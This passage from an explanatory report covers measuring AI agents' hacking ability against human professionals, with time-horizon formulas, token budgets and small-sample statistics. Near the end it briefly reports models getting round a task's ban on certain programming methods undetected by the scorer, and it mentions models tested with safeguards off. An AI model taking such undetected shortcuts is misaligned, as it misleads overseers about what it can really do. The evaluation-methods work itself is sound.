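Both sides of the cost comparison are incomplete. The $60 an hour is based on an average American salary of $125,034 and excludes an employer's other costs. The study paid participants about $200 an hour, if they worked the ten hours. The agent's figure covers only the fees for using the models, not the time of the team member who watched the agent at all times, ready to stop it.

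Ten participants are too few to rank agents reliably against security professionals in general, and Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether the participants or the agents could have avoided detection. The researchers plan to build replicas because a live network can't be reset to repeat the trial.

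The agent's design may also have drawn on a human attempt at the same network. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how P2 had worked, but it is unclear from the appendix whether the scored runs used this version. If they did, the agent had an advantage that none of the professionals had.

The choice between ARTEMIS and CyAgent made a much larger difference on the live university network than on competition tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS, ahead of half the professionals, and 19.4 with CyAgent, behind all of them.

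## Converting success rates into hours of human work

A human baseline gives each task a length in hours, and test runs give a model's success rate on it. These are combined to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability. Kwa and colleagues developed the standard calculation for software tasks. Researchers who applied it to hacking have published time horizons from six minutes to more than ten hours. Much of that range comes from differences in the human times and token budgets rather than in the models.

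### The logistic curve

The evaluator first gives each task a human time, t. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale that gives less weight to one very slow person. The model then attempts each task several times (about eight in their study), and the evaluator fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates its success rate to t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

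The 50% horizon is h. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t divides the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the software tasks, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 3.2 hours would then have these success rates:

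| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 77% |
| 1.6 hours | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% |
| 6.4 hours | 35% |
| 12.8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 39 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' data, in which the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

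Requiring 99% reliability would shorten the same model's horizon to just under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

These conversions depend on the shape of the curve. METR mentions an alternative in which a long task is a chain of steps, each with the same chance of failure, so success falls exponentially with task length. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 62 minutes instead of 39, but the model would finish only 6% of the 12.8-hour tasks instead of 23%.

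If β is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

The calculation is a variant of item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate both pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed the difficulty in advance from the human times. Peters argues that the main benefit is legibility, since a policymaker can understand a six-minute task more easily than a score on an abstract scale. The drawback is that any error in the human times directly causes an error in the horizon.

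Averaging only the successful attempts makes a task that most people fail look shorter than it is. METR's later method corrects for this by lengthening the human time when the human success rate is known. For a benchmark on which people completed 72% of the tasks, METR divided each task's human time by 0.72. A CTF challenge that 5% of teams solved would need a far larger correction, and organisers rarely know how many of the other 95% tried.

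### What a three-hour horizon means

The horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work, not how long the model works. A model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker could therefore find the model dependable or useless, depending on which of these tasks the target resembles.

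Each task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. By the same reasoning, checking a thousand servers for one known weakness is a short task, however many hours it takes in total. In a long hacking task, each step depends on what the attacker learned from the previous one.

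Some published descriptions make a 50% horizon sound more reliable than it is. Petrov and Volkov wrote that agents could "reliably solve" challenges that take a person up to an hour, but an hour is the length at which the agents succeed half the time. With β at 0.6, they would succeed 80% of the time on challenges that take a person about 12 minutes.

### Four estimates for hacking

| Estimate | Human times | Limit on the model | Horizon | Doubling time |
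|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters (2025) | First solve times for Cybench, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | 15 or 25 tool calls on competition tasks | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov (2025) | Hack The Box records, from first opening the challenge to submitting the flag | Set by the competition | About 1 hour at 50% | None given |
| Lyptus Research (2026) | Professionals' completions and estimates | 2 million tokens | 3.1 to 3.2 hours at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
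| AISI (2026) | Timed experts for just over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months before Mythos Preview |

Peters used 552 tasks, most of them single terminal commands that take a person seconds or a few minutes. The other 190 were competition challenges. Each model attempted each task once, except that Peters gave the two oldest models a zero on all the challenges without running them. Few tasks took people longer than about ten minutes, so a few lucky solves could noticeably change a strong model's horizon. Peters suspects this is why o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

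Petrov and Volkov based their estimate on Cyber Apocalypse, the larger of Palisade's two events. It is unclear whose hour they measured, because they attribute it to the median participant in the text but to "top 1% human teams" in the graph's caption. Both could be right if the hour is the median among the top 1%. The hour would then apply to some 40 to 80 strong teams, depending on whether the 1% is of scoring or registered teams, and an ordinary competitor would need longer. When Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with larger and smaller shares of the top teams, the horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude.

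Lyptus Research tested models released between 2019 and early 2026. According to Clark, GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months among models from 2024 onwards. The two newest models were above both trend lines.

The Lyptus study grew out of Peters's, but its horizon is 32 times as long. About ten months separate o3 from Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of five months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 4, from six minutes to 24. The remaining factor of 8 must come from faster progress than the trend or from changes in the study. Lyptus had professionals help with the human times, gave the models a larger budget, and used different tasks. Plotted on one graph, the two published figures would imply a doubling time of two months, mostly because the measurement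 had changed.

AISI's results are easier to reconcile with those of Lyptus. AISI gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Five more months at AISI's doubling time would bring that to 33 minutes, and Lyptus's 3.2 hours corresponds to 39 minutes at 80%. The match is rough, since AISI doesn't count Sonnet 4.5 among the leading models for hacking, and its figure for the leading models would be higher. Still, two separate sets of tasks, each using some completion times from professionals, give horizons of the same order of magnitude.

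The doubling times agree more closely than the horizons do. They lie between 4.7 and 5.7 months for recent models, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software. But AISI's own estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, so these estimates can change quickly. Each trend is based on only a handful of models, though AISI's doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out each model in turn.

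Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. AISI said at the time that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Errors in the human times

Suppose every human time is wrong by the same factor c, perhaps because the people who set the baseline were all unusually fast. Replacing t with ct moves the curve along the time axis, so the horizon h becomes ch. On the graph of log₂ h against release date, every point shifts by log₂ c, so the line keeps its slope and the doubling time doesn't change.

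If the estimated human times are all off by a factor of c, the model trend reaches any given horizon D × log₂ c months earlier or later, where D is the doubling time in months. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months when the horizon doubles every five months. The choice of baseline group can matter as much. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's software problems, a difference that would shift the dates by 12 to 21 months at the same doubling time.

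Kwa and colleagues point out that even if their horizons are wrong by a factor of 10, the trend still leads in under a decade to agents that can do days or weeks of software work. An error that large matters little for a long-range forecast, but it could change the conclusion about whether this year's model can carry out an attack that takes a specialist a full day.

Smaller errors in the estimates of human time shift the dates less. AISI once estimated the expert time for its simulated network "The Last Ones" at 14 hours, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives roughly 20. If the estimate for every task in a suite were off by that ratio, the dates would move by about two and a half months at a 4.7-month doubling time.

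An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious because it changes the trend. If the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to a power γ, then on a logarithmic scale the distances between tasks and the growth of the horizon are both multiplied by γ. The doubling time is therefore divided by γ.

For example, an expert might judge ten-minute tasks correctly but estimate that ten-hour tasks take five hours. The true times differ by a factor of 60 and the recorded ones by a factor of 30, which makes γ about 0.83. A true doubling time of five months would then be measured as six. If the expert instead estimated five minutes for the ten-minute tasks and judged the ten-hour tasks correctly, γ would be 1.17 and progress would look faster than it is, with a measured doubling time of 4.3 months.

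Kwa and colleagues suspected the second kind of error in the programming benchmark where the horizon doubled every 70 days instead of 143. Errors in the human times could explain the whole difference only if γ were about 2, so that a task that truly took ten times as long as another was recorded as taking a hundred times as long. Errors that large are unlikely, so other differences between the benchmarks probably contributed.

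The direction of the error in hacking data is harder to guess. Elapsed times from competitions include sleep on long challenges but not on short ones, which pushes γ above 1, but estimators who overlook wrong turns probably miss more of them on long tasks, which pushes γ below 1. Peters's data contain both elapsed and estimated times, so the five-month doubling time could be too long or too short.

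Comparisons between models avoid part of the problem. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in their horizons were highly correlated, because a suite with easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. A delay between two groups of models is also unaffected by c. Lyptus found that GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, and that gap would be the same if all its human times were half the true values. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for newer open models by comparing their scores directly with those of earlier closed models, which requires no human times.

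An error in the doubling time shifts a forecast more the further one extrapolates, whereas an error in c delays it by a fixed amount. Going from 3.2 hours to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work, takes 5.7 doublings, or 27 months at AISI's newer rate and 46 at its older one. AISI's revision between November and February therefore moved this forecast by about as much as a tenfold error in all the human times would.

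### Token budgets

Horizons also depend on the token budget. In Lyptus's test, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that the horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the recent rate of progress that Lyptus measured, it would take about ten months for new models to bring an increase of that size.

Some of that increase may come from giving the model a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Suppose that the model made one attempt at each task, that each rerun started from scratch, and that the outcomes of the two attempts were independent. With β at 0.6, the reruns would then raise the horizon from 3.1 to 8.6 hours even with the same budget.

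That is an upper limit, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the tasks near the horizon divided as they did for GPT-5, with a third always solved and a third never solved, a second attempt would raise success on them from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if the attempts were independent. The larger budget probably explains most of the rise. Running a new set of attempts on every task at 10 million tokens would measure its effect properly.

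AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says this understates what the newest models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and expects that results would still improve with more. Because recent models gain the most from a larger budget, a fixed limit lowers their measured horizons more than those of earlier models and makes progress look slower than it is. Lyptus drew the same conclusion from its test.

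METR, by contrast, originally gave models enough computing power for their scores to level off, and it still checks whether each model had enough tokens. This comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, but it is expensive for models that keep improving as the budget grows. Horizons from METR and AISI can therefore differ even if the tasks and human times are equally good.

Peters limited the agent to 25 tool calls, meaning it could run a command or use another tool at most 25 times. This restricts long tasks more than short ones. An expert who needs six hours for a challenge probably runs far more than 25 commands, so the limit may have ruled out some long challenges regardless of the model's skill. It would also have made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter, which is another possible reason for the gap between six minutes and three hours.

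### When models solve the longest tasks

A model's horizon can be measured only if the model fails often enough. If it succeeds on every attempt at every task, the curve fits better the larger h becomes, so the calculation gives no upper bound. Long horizons are also hard to tell apart when the score is merely close to perfect. With β at 0.6, a model with a horizon of 500 hours would succeed on 96% of its attempts at a 12-hour task, and a model with a horizon of 5,000 hours would succeed on 99.5%. Distinguishing between them would take many attempts at many such tasks.

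Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so consistently on AISI's six longest tasks that both models have very large upper error bars on its graph. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons at all. With the limit, it can calculate them, but they partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a horizon of about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. The longest task in the suite behind AISI's earlier horizons takes 12 hours. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, the figure comes from extending the curve beyond the data and is better read as "more than half a day" than as 14 hours.

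In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly about software, though some are in cybersecurity.

A ceiling can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines why some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them, although the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some tests had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests meant to last for years now reach their limit within months.

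Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but someone has to time experts on them. AISI has turned to harder simulated networks instead. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones". Both models in the title, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in that headline are the model's time and don't indicate how long a person would need.

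These results, from December 2026, are strong evidence of a jump in ability, but they are hard to convert into a horizon. One network is a single task, and a model that always solves it could have a horizon of any length beyond the time that task takes a human. That time is also harder to establish for Zero Energy than for "The Last Ones", where AISI could estimate how long each of the 32 planned steps would take an expert and add up the results. The designers of Zero Energy planted no route into the network, so there are no planned steps to add up, and the only way to learn the human time may be to have experts attack the network.

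### When human time fails to predict success

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. The slope β measures how far this is true. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a β below 0.25. Below that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At a slope of 0.25, the 80% horizon would be about 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and neither would be very informative about what the model can do.

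METR found several measures of length that fail this test. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because each answer depends on only a few moments of the video. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

A shallow slope can produce a long horizon. Clark describes an MIT study of about 3,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, in which models from late 2025 succeeded on 50% of tasks that take a person a week and 70% of those that take an hour. If a week means 40 working hours, these two points imply a β of about 0.16, well below METR's threshold. The 80% horizon on the same curve would be about six minutes. A model with a one-week horizon on these tasks could therefore be less reliable on a one-hour task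 than a model with a horizon of one working day on METR's tasks.

The slope can also flatten as models improve. On a test of graduate-level science questions, METR found that human time predicted an older model's success but barely predicted a much stronger model's. The few questions that the stronger model still got wrong were not especially long. The same is likely to happen with hacking suites when models solve nearly all the tasks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks with up to 50 million tokens, yet in AISI's later results it solved all of the longest tasks on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million. AISI had received a stronger version in the meantime, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the tasks that the model failed were hard for some reason other than length.

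There are many such reasons in hacking. A puzzle may depend on an obscure fact that a specialist knows and the model doesn't, or on a graphical program that the agent can't operate. Peters adds that a single wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong, whereas a programmer usually gets an error message and can try again. Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect in software, where models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

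Evaluators can check for this by publishing success rates at each task length along with the horizon. Many CTF benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β. METR works around this by assuming that β is 0.6 and finding the h that would produce the observed score. On METR's own software tasks, the result was usually within 25% of the full calculation. On a competitive programming benchmark, whose true slope was much steeper, the method exaggerated the growth in the horizon. METR warns that the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length, as it now is for the strongest models on most hacking benchmarks.

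## Statistical problems in comparing people with models

A time horizon, rank or percentage is only as reliable as the human times and success rates used to calculate it. Most comparisons in cybersecurity use a few dozen tasks and a handful of people per task. With samples this small, seemingly minor decisions, such as how to count a person who gave up, can change the result severalfold.

### People who give up

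Suppose ten people attempt a task. Four solve it, in 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and six give up after 8 hours. Those six times are censored, because the evaluator knows only that each person would have needed more than 8 hours. Three defensible calculations give very different estimates of the task's length.

| Method | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | (1 × 2 × 3 × 4)^(1/4) | 2.2 hours |
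| The same, divided by the success rate | 2.2 / 0.4 | 5.5 hours |
| Mean of an exponential model with censored times | (10 + 48) / 4 | 14.5 hours |

The geometric mean leaves out 48 of the 58 hours that people worked. The exponential model assumes that a person has the same chance of solving the task in every hour. Its estimate is the total hours worked divided by the number of solutions, so 14.5 hours is also the average labour per solution, even if the model is wrong.

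The median solve time is safer to report than the mean because it depends less on the choice of model. The exponential model puts the median at 10 hours. A lognormal model fitted to the same ten people gives a similar median, 10.5 hours, but a mean of about 32 hours. Without any model, the evaluator can still state that 4 of the 10 people solved the task and that the median time was over 8 hours.

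Both models assume that people who stop at a given point had the same prospects as those who carry on, which is often untrue. Kwa and colleagues admit that their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. In the human trials for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles for testing AI, failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1. If the six people in the example had each quit after one hour, the exponential estimate would have been 4 hours instead of 14.5, with the same four successes.

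In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says it leaves out failed human attempts because people can fail for irrelevant reasons, and accepts that counting them would increase its estimates of task length. But a model's failures count against it whatever their cause. When Kwa and colleagues also counted failures against their contractors, who could be paid for up to 8 hours per task, the human time horizon came out at about 1.5 hours. The researchers consider that figure artificially low, with some reason, but it shows how much the comparison depends on treating people and models differently.

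The remedy is to fix a time limit, pay people to keep working until they reach it, and record why anyone stops sooner. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats an attempt that runs out of time as censored, but one that ends in an unrecoverable state as never succeeding. A hacking trial could apply the same rule to someone who permanently crashes the target.

Nobody in the example solved the task between the fourth hour and the eighth. Perhaps the task gets no easier with effort after the fourth hour, or perhaps the six people remaining were the weaker ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves for AI agents have the same ambiguity. A curve that seems to show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on can equally come from tasks of unequal difficulty, each with a constant risk of failure.

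Time and token limits censor a model's results too. *Harness or Model?* (2026) re-examined 81 runs in which coding agents hit a 20-minute limit. An earlier version of the analysis had counted them as failures, but 22 had already produced a correct solution. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks when capped at 2.5 million tokens but solved it on every attempt without the cap, so its failures under the cap are like those of a person who ran out of time.

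### One try against several

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each try has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five tries and a 0.2% chance of solving it all five times. Any of these figures might appear in a report as the model's success rate.

To choose between them, the evaluator has to decide how a human team's repeated guesses compare with a model's runs. Teams can usually submit several wrong flags. They try many approaches in a weekend and remember what failed, while a new run of a model normally starts from nothing. A person's session is therefore most like one long run in which the model may submit several answers, and five separate runs are most like five people working alone. If each of those people also had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would also be 83%. Comparing the model's best of five with one person's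 session would then give the model a 53-point lead only because it had five attempts and the person had one.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts guesses separately from runs in its Cybench tests. An agent may submit up to three flags within a run, but its score is the average of three runs, not the best. Evaluators who also want a best-of-five figure should measure it directly, because the 83% assumes that the model has a 30% chance on every task. If the model always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, its best-of-five rate is still 30%.

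### Five successes in six tasks

Suppose a model solves five of six tasks, or 83%. The textbook standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 15 percentage points here, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 54% to 113%. For a model that solves all six, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed score. A score of five out of six gives an interval of 44% to 97%, and six out of six gives 61% to 100%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview got these scores on AISI's longest tasks under the token cap, so those six tasks can't establish which model is better at long tasks in general.

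Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports that these two methods work best on small sets of pass/fail data. Neither method makes up for having too few tasks. An evaluator needs about 53 tasks to estimate a success rate of about 83% to within 10 percentage points.

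When people and a model attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare their results task by task. Suppose the model solved 28 of 40 tasks and a human team solved 24. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't help determine which is better. That leaves the tasks only one of them solved, perhaps six for the model and two for the team. If the two were equally capable, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time.

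### Few people per task

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. This corresponds to a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 0.78. Averaging n successful attempts on the log scale divides sigma by √n. Expert estimates of task length are noisier, with a sigma of 1.05.

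| Evidence for one task's length | 95% range around the true value |
|---|---|
| One expert estimate | Factor of 7.8 either way |
| One timed success | Factor of 4.6 |
| Four timed successes | Factor of 2.1 |
| Fourteen timed successes | Factor of 1.5 |

If 40% of attempts succeed, fourteen successes take about 35 attempts, and nobody is likely to pay for that many on an eight-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, including failures, and uses an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of tasks. The long tasks have the least evidence. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

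METR's figures come mostly from software tasks, but human solve times for hacking puzzles seem to vary about as much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives human solve times for five CTF challenges. On four of them, the standard deviation was about as large as the mean or larger. The longest challenge had a mean of 7.7 hours and a standard deviation of 9.1 hours. In a lognormal distribution, a standard deviation equal to the mean corresponds to a sigma of 0.83. The solvers ranged from beginners to experts, so times might vary less within a group of similar skill.

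Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the noise in human times, but not among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be counted among them if its recorded time was too high. METR's rough correction for noise would shorten the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. Because collecting more timings of long tasks is so expensive, the practical remedy is to include the error in the human times in the final interval.

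### Repeated runs and different people

Running a model ten times on each of 20 tasks produces 200 results, but they are worth far less than 200 separate tasks. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, the repeats add nothing. The standard error is 11 percentage points, as it would be with one run each, whereas treating the 200 results as independent gives 3.5. In general, R runs on each of T tasks are worth about

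TR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

independent results, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 results are worth 36.

This correlation is strong in practice. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs by model and METR task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent, with the success rates that the horizon curve predicts, about 60% would be. Zhao cites a reanalysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas independent runs and the typical slope of 0.6 would have made it about 7 times shorter. Models are therefore more consistent on a given task than their horizon curves suggest, so another try is less likely to succeed after a failure.

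Differences between people are easy to confuse with differences between runs. If half of all specialists can always solve a task and the other half never can, and a model solves it in half its runs, both score 50%. Given five tries, the model succeeds at least once 97% of the time, but a specialist picked at random still succeeds only 50% of the time. An evaluator who tests each person once can't tell whether people differ in ability or each person's results vary between tries. Giving each person several comparable tasks would help, because it shows whether the same people keep succeeding.

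Repeated attempts at a single task can still be used to compare models on that task. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 83% for its success rate. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If both models had a success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Another 50 attempts by each model could settle which is better on this network, but would reveal little about their performance on others.

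### Resampling tasks and runs together

A hierarchical bootstrap takes account of these layers by imitating how the data arose. METR's version draws families of similar tasks at random from its suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It fits the horizon to this artificial data set and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. AISI draws 1,000 such samples of tasks and runs.

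METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. It reduced the upper limit for this model from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times by expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more.

Resampling can't produce failures that weren't in the original data, so a model that solved every task will solve every task in each artificial data set. If a model failed only one long task, about a third of the data sets will omit that task, and in those the horizon may have almost no upper bound. This helps explain the very large upper error bars for AISI's strongest models. Bowyer and colleagues also found that a plain bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks.

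METR's interval leaves out the noise in human times, because every artificial data set reuses the same task lengths. An evaluator could include this noise by also resampling the people who attempted each task or, for a task without timings, drawing its length from a plausible range around the expert's estimate.

### Published solutions

If a model has memorised published solutions to a share c of the tasks and would solve a share s of the others, it scores c + (1 − c)s. A model that solves 60% of new tasks and 80% of equally hard old ones would have memorised solutions to half the old ones.

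A gap of that size is hard to establish with small task sets. With 40 old tasks and 40 new ones, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from almost zero to 40 points. METR ran a similar check by leaving out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the fall came from five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on this kind of work elsewhere, so METR suspects that the fall mainly reflects the small number of tasks.

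Training on a test's topics can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were, and that their topics were public. A company that trained on those topics, even by chance, could raise its model's time horizon. The best protection is a set of private tasks that people have solved under the same conditions. Entering the model in a live competition also works, but only once per event.

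### Broken tasks and shortcuts

Moving an old CTF challenge to a new server can break it, and the model then fails a task that nobody could solve. If one task in 50 is broken, a flawless model scores 98%. A few broken short tasks could also make a model look better at long ones, because when a strong model fails an easy task, the fitted curve flattens and extends further towards long tasks. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

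Kwa and colleagues checked that, for each task, at least one person could complete it from the instructions. For a hacking test, that person should work on the same copy of the target as the model, since a solve in the original competition only proves that the original target worked.

Unintended shortcuts, by contrast, raise the score. In one of Kwa and colleagues' tasks, models sometimes got round a ban on certain programming methods in a way the automatic scorer couldn't detect, though this made no meaningful difference to the results. In Sperisen and colleagues' rerun of the RAND challenges, a model benefited from progress left behind by an earlier model. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks and takes a shortcut in 3 of them, its score is 30% or 22.5%, depending on whether the shortcuts count. An attacker would use such shortcuts, so there is a case for publishing both figures. To compare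 skills, though, evaluators need the lower figure and have to look for the same behaviour in people. Kwa and colleagues recorded their contractors' screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

### Tasks chosen for their results

Benchmark designers want tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, so they often look at results before deciding which tasks to keep. Suppose a model and a human expert both have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. A designer runs the model once and keeps the 50 or so tasks it failed. The expert then solves about half of these. If the designer uses that same run to score the model, it gets zero, although the model and the expert are equally good.

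Fresh runs would bring the model back to 50% in this example. In reality, some tasks are harder for one model than for another, so a set of tasks that one model failed will still be biased against it after a rerun. The bias favours the model when organisers choose tasks that agents can do, as Palisade did for its first competition.

Dropping tasks that people failed inflates the measured human success rate. For their shortest tasks, Kwa and colleagues dropped any that more than one tester had failed, which reduced the set from 71 to 66. If four testers each had an 80% chance of success on every task, this rule would raise their measured success rate to 87.5%. Kwa and colleagues avoided the equivalent bias from model results by writing these tasks before any model had tried them. Researchers can generally avoid such bias by choosing tasks without looking at results, or by using one group's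 results to choose tasks and another group's for scoring.

Even an unbiased procedure for choosing tasks produces a set with its own quirks. METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which shows where difficulty stays flat as time increases.

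### Unequal tools and teams

Some of the clearest evidence that testing conditions affect comparisons between people and models comes from outside cybersecurity. *HumanVQA* gave 20 models and 153 people the same questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 models beat them. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, only 6 did. Hacking trials also have conditions that can put people at a disadvantage, such as an unfamiliar laptop, a ban on web searches or a one-hour limit.

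METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as its agents, but some overheads still affect people and agents differently. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded human time of ten minutes may therefore include only a few minutes of problem-solving.

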